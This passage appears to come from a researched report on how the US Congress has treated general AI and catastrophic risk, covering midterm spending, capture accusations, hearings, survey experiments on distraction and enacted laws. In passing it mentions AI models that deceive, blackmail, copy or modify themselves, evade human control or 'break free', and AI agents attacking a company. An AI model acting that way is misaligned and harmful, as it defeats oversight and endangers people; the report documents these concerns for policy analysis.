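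Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Small gifts to candidates certain to win are a cheap way to earn goodwill, and they make a group's record look better. For example, the cryptocurrency industry's largest network boasted of a 92 percent success rate but won only 10 of 18 competitive races, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

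Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham. The network's support for Graham totalled $4.8 million, according to press reports. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned on the cost of living. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

The midterm results are poor evidence of what voters thought about catastrophic risk. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races were in trouble whoever paid for their advertisements. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans defeated by the time it published had records favourable to AI, but without the same figure for Republicans who won, we can't tell whether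 those records hurt them. It also found that the parties' average positions were close on AI safety and far apart on data centres. The clearest lesson for members of Congress was probably about electricity bills and local building projects. Altman had concluded before the vote that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The charge of capture

Some critics say a small group of wealthy believers placed its people in government and drew attention away from harm that AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that Congress could focus on technology for only a short time: "If you only have one shot, what do you do?" Civil rights groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who attended Schumer's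 first forum, thought these groups had far less money and were much less organised.

The other accusation is that AI companies encourage fear because they want rules that keep out competitors. Raji said only a few firms could cope with licensing. Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that sincere reformers were providing cover for companies that wanted protection from start-ups. Senator Ted Cruz, who had asked a panel about Skynet in 2016, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside". In 2025 Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Andreessen and Sacks were investors who stood to gain from light regulation, so their accusation needs the same scrutiny as the companies' warnings.

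Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller developers. That is true of a rule like Biden's, which applied only above a very high threshold of computing power. A licence that every developer needed would have the effect Raji feared. The companies' behaviour also fits badly with a joint plan to win protection through licensing. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licences in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners", and OpenAI stopped pressing for them.

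Moskovitz had promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his own foundation. He no longer stands to gain personally, but the foundation's money now depends partly on Anthropic's success, so the policy groups it supports still have a conflict of interest.

Levine and Zwetsloot could also point to how much their organisations had disclosed. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and Horizon names its fellows, and Politico used both. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had led the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted fuller disclosure of where the fellows came from. The published records cover who received money well but contain little about what the recipients did. Only a leaked email showed that Alstott was circulating a licensing plan.

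Scientists who did not need the funders' money shared the worry. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about it. Stuart Russell is a less clear example, because Open Philanthropy gave his Berkeley centre about $5.5 million in 2016, but he had warned publicly about advanced AI two years earlier. The funder seems to have chosen someone who already agreed with it. These examples make it unlikely that the funders invented the concern, but they don't settle whether it is justified, since equally eminent scientists, such as Andrew Ng, think it is overblown.

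The dates are the strongest evidence against the claim that the network planted the idea. Representative Brad Sherman put superhuman AI into a bill in 2003, and the White House defined general AI in 2016, before CSET or Horizon existed. Brockman told senators about general AI several months before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The money may still have made the idea more prominent and paid for the detailed proposals, such as licences, that came with it in 2023. Many members asked their own questions, but they often depended on the companies for facts. For example, Neal Dunn's 2025 question about blackmail came from Clark's newsletter.

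## Whether attention moved toward catastrophic risk

Talk of general AI brought catastrophic risk into congressional hearings, mostly in 2023 and again in 2026, but very little about the subject has become law. "Attention" can mean what members of Congress say or how they vote, and they can talk about extinction without voting for more than research grants. The available evidence covers members' statements, the content of a few hearings, public opinion, and what happened to bills and orders.

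### Members who talk about general AI

Congress's attention to AI was growing well before ChatGPT. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), mentions of AI in legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–2018 and the next one, in which 173 pieces of legislation dealt with or mentioned AI. These figures cover AI of every kind, and general AI probably accounts for little of the rise, since federal bodies were still describing it as decades away.

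The closest thing to a count for general AI is *What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It used Anthropic's Claude to search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, then used GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk and how much they focused on China. Claude found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members. Roughly 20 members, or about 4 percent of Congress, took AGI seriously.

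The post names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. It describes six of the Republicans as worried only or mostly about losing a race with China, compared with one of the Democrats, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. So about a third of this small group take general AI seriously without concluding that it might be a catastrophe. Brad Sherman, who put superhuman AI into the 2003 nanotechnology bill, still worries that it might be. He recalls that when our ancestors were the new, cleverer species, "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals."

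The author calls the scores noisy, and some of them are doubtful. For example, the post's evidence for Eric Burlison is a remark that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which someone who thought AGI impossible could also say. The scores are also a single snapshot, so they can't show a trend. Sherman and Bill Foster had raised the subject before ChatGPT, and most of the others seem to have taken it up afterwards.

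### Six hearings and a collection of statements

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied what witnesses and senators had in common at the six "Oversight of A.I." hearings that Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Three were the hearings with Sam Altman, Stuart Russell and the former insiders, and the others were about legislation, journalism and election deepfakes.

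Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines, usually about three, and grouped them into themes. Leach was looking for shared understandings of AI, especially ones based on older ideas about progress or on the industry's view of the public interest. The approach draws heavily on Langdon Winner, the political scientist who told the House in 2003 that he hoped machines would never surpass people.

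Leach found three common understandings of AI among witnesses and senators. The first was that AI could bring enormous benefits. Leach includes Russell's estimate of $14 quadrillion here, although Russell gave it while warning about extinction. The second was that AI was inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle, as Cory Booker had four months earlier, and Blumenthal did not think a pause would happen. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was the belief that American companies' success promotes American values.

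Senators heard warnings of catastrophe, but these did not become common ground as the benefits of AI did. Leach thinks the hearings did push present harms aside, but more because of hope than fear, since promises to cure cancer or stop climate change made bias and pollution seem like acceptable tradeoffs.

Some of Leach's claims are too strong. Leach writes in the abstract that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and in the text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 people. Eight have only an industry label, and five have a mixed or former one, including Helen Toner and William Saunders, who had come to criticise OpenAI. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power, but Altman proposed licences at the first hearing and Blumenthal drafted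 a licensing plan that autumn.

Six hearings by one subcommittee, under one chairman, cannot represent Congress as a whole. Leach does not report how often each theme came up or compare these hearings with earlier ones, so the study can't show whether attention moved toward catastrophic risk. A researcher looking for ideas that serve the industry may also overlook a fear that several witnesses shared.

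Wasil and Durgin (2024) had the opposite bias in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, because they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Their five American examples on safety are the 2023 testimony of Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, the Senate roadmap's passage on AGI, the Romney framework, and a remark by Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Beyer thought even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserved attention, since "one in a 1000 happens".

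Wasil and Durgin concluded that policymakers had recently begun to discuss AGI and its risks. Their examples support this but cannot show how many policymakers agreed, and Wasil and Durgin say that their search was not systematic and did not test for trends. Roll Call noted in June 2024 that the Senate roadmap and its associated material mentioned existential risks just once.

### Whether fear of the future crowds out present harms

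The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to future catastrophes comes at the expense of people AI is already harming. *Nature*'s editors made this claim in June 2023, and *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, warned that such narratives shifted money and "legislative attention". The concern was not limited to the industry's critics, as Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also worried about speculation crowding out nearer problems.

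Four researchers explained in the magazine *Noema* that this might happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it. But *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a late-2023 essay, points out that worry about extinction might instead draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or make people look harder at AI's other faults.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test so far, a set of three survey experiments. The researchers recruited 10,800 people online in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control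 group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

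| Rating | Study 1 (February) | Study 2 (May) | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (n.s., borderline) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study fits the distraction hypothesis, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The third study had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one, so it was not an exact repeat. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

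These ratings may not capture the distraction that critics fear. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a Senate committee has to divide limited hearing days between them. Legislators also hear repeated warnings over years from witnesses and lobbyists who want particular laws, whereas the participants read five headlines and answered immediately. Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich.

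The public's views could still influence legislators indirectly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Members of Congress who follow voters' worries therefore have more reason to address present harms than extinction.

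The late-2023 essay found little sign that concern about catastrophic risk had distracted policymakers from present harms. President Biden's order dealt with present harms as well as dangerous models, and between June and November 2023 members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Funding for groups concerned with present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost quadrupling its annual support. The essay counted Britain's AI Safety Summit as weak evidence of distraction, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with existential risk.

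This evidence covers only a few months, and foundations may decide on grants long before announcing them. The author also works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the camp that worries about extinction. But later events have mostly supported the same conclusion. At a private House meeting about AI in April 2026, members brought up fake pornography, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's energy use, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min). In September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen alongside groups that campaign on extinction. They also asked Congress to protect state AI laws and mentioned children's use of chatbots.

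### What became law

Congress has enacted far more about AI than its reputation suggests. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, examined 147 enacted laws and sections of laws from January 2020 to March 2025. (AGORA is the Observatory's database of AI policy documents.) Of these, 111 came from annual defence laws and 36 from 19 other laws. The most common subject was military use and public safety.

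Most of the 147 provisions order studies, fund research or training, bring agencies and companies together, or tell officials to write more policy. Very few set requirements for AI systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory also found that fewer provisions address risks or harms than offer support or propose similar measures. Security was the most common risk, followed by reliability and safety, but "safety" here includes ordinary matters such as whether a military vehicle can navigate without GPS. The Observatory reports no separate tag for loss of control, so its counts cannot show exactly how many provisions concern it.

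The Observatory belongs to the centre that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. If that funding had affected its analysis, one might expect it to exaggerate Congress's interest in catastrophic risk, but its findings point the other way.

The next table lists the main provisions on general AI, superintelligence or loss of control, with the closest ones on catastrophic risk.

| Year | Measure | What it did or would have done | Outcome |
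|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Nanotechnology law | Makes officials consider AI that exceeds human capacity as a societal concern | In force |
| 2017 | FUTURE of AI Act | Define general AI and set up an advisory committee | Died in committee |
| 2022 | Global catastrophic risk law | Makes officials assess threats, including emerging technologies | In force |
| 2023 | Biden's executive order | Made companies report on models that might evade human control | Trump revoked it in 2025 |
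| 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | License developers of advanced models | Congress did not enact it |
| 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Review safeguards on frontier models | Died with that Congress |
| 2024 | China commission's proposal | Fund a race to AGI | Congress did not enact it |
| 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Require tests, including for loss of control | Not passed |
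| 2025 | Section 1535 of the defence law | Makes a Pentagon committee study AGI and human override | In force; committee ends in December 2027 |
| 2026 | Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban superintelligence | Not passed |
| 2026 | SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Let a regulator block dangerous models | Not passed |

The three laws in force impose duties on officials but not on AI developers. Biden's order was the only measure that did, and it lasted less than 15 months. The accord of September 2026 covers some of the same ground, but it is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* described most federal regulation of AI as a mix of agency assessments, existing legal powers and voluntary commitments.

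Bills about present harms mostly failed too. An exception was the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. No comparable federal law punishes a company for losing control of a model. If concern about extinction had displaced concern about present harms in Congress, it would have been more likely to pass a law on loss of control and none on present harms.

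### ChatGPT, China and the incidents of 2026

Warnings about general AI changed little before 2023. Neither Sherman's in 2003 nor Greg Brockman's in 2018 persuaded the government to regulate it. In the eleven months after ChatGPT's release, senators held hearings on general AI and the President ordered companies to report on dangerous models. The arguments were similar to the earlier ones, but members of Congress could now try the technology themselves.

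ChatGPT and the expert warnings were connected causes, since ChatGPT also changed what experts such as Bengio told Congress. Years of research on AI safety had given the witnesses specific proposals, such as tests for self-replication. Without that work, officials might have responded to ChatGPT mainly with rules on cheating and misinformation. ChatGPT probably made officials pay attention to the warnings, which then influenced what they asked for.

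Rivalry with China kept members of Congress interested in general AI but often drew their attention away from its dangers. The Congressional Research Service saw federal attention shifting from safety to security in Trump's second term. The defence law of December 2025 contains 37 sections on AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. One of them, Section 1532, gives the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. Section 1535, on AGI, calls for a committee to study and plan. A member who thought general AI was close could support both sections, but the DeepSeek section required quicker and more definite action.

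Fear of losing control of AI also appeared in China. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese standards body that told AI providers to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. They also quote a paper from Peking University's computer science department that called an intelligence explosion catastrophic by default. American donors and companies may have helped bring the idea to Congress, but their influence does not easily explain why Chinese officials and scientists also took it seriously.

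*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and lawmakers were calling the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". In September, Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating a safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people close to the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction.

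This is the most direct evidence that a warning about extinction influenced senior legislators. Cruz had joked about Skynet ten years earlier. But the sources were anonymous. Coxon also resigned in a year when AI agents had already attacked a real company, so the warning might have had less effect if it had come a year earlier.

The draft bill was a large change. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that it would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, a standard lawyers call a duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, added that the draft would also override state AI laws, a step the coalition opposed in its letter two days later.

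The negotiations did not last the month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. Other efforts met similar trouble:

- Josh Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill in mid-September, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
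- A Republican objection blocked a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.
- The next defence bill, a possible vehicle for AI provisions, had passed only the House and a Senate committee by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense*.

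George Whitesides, a California Democrat, had also introduced a bipartisan bill in August to monitor self-improving AI. *What Washington says about AGI* does not list him among the members who took AGI seriously in January, so interest had probably spread beyond that group by August.

### The terms officials used

The words in official texts have changed along with the subject, but "transformative AI" never caught on as a technical term. The late-2023 essay on distraction follows Open Philanthropy's usage in discussing the possibility that transformative AI will arrive in the coming decades. Wasil and Durgin begin their paper by calling AI "a transformative technology", which means only that it is important. The Romney framework likewise predicted that AI could "transform our way of life".

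In its technical sense, "transformative AI" refers to an event that has not happened yet, so anyone who calls today's AI transformative is almost certainly using the word in its ordinary sense. A count of the word in federal documents would therefore measure enthusiasm for AI more than expectations of an upheaval.

"AGI" has remained in use mainly as something for officials to define, forecast or study. The White House did this in 2016, the Senate working group asked committees to do it in 2024, and Congress asked the Pentagon to do it in 2025. Congress has never enacted a definition of AGI, so the term has not determined who a rule applies to.

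Proposals to regulate developers, including the Romney framework and several of the 2026 bills, more often used "frontier AI." A regulator can identify frontier models, like the "dual-use foundation models" in Biden's order, without comparing them with people. The drawback is that a model that needs close supervision one year may have fallen behind the frontier two years later but still be just as dangerous.

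"Superintelligence" entered legislation later, in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill and then in Bernie Sanders' proposed ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Within three weeks, Trump had announced "Super Intelligence" as the new name for AI, and Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) had explained what the phrase originally meant.

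Axios also reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his plan. Brockman, now the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. No federal law required OpenAI to act differently if a model qualified as AGI.
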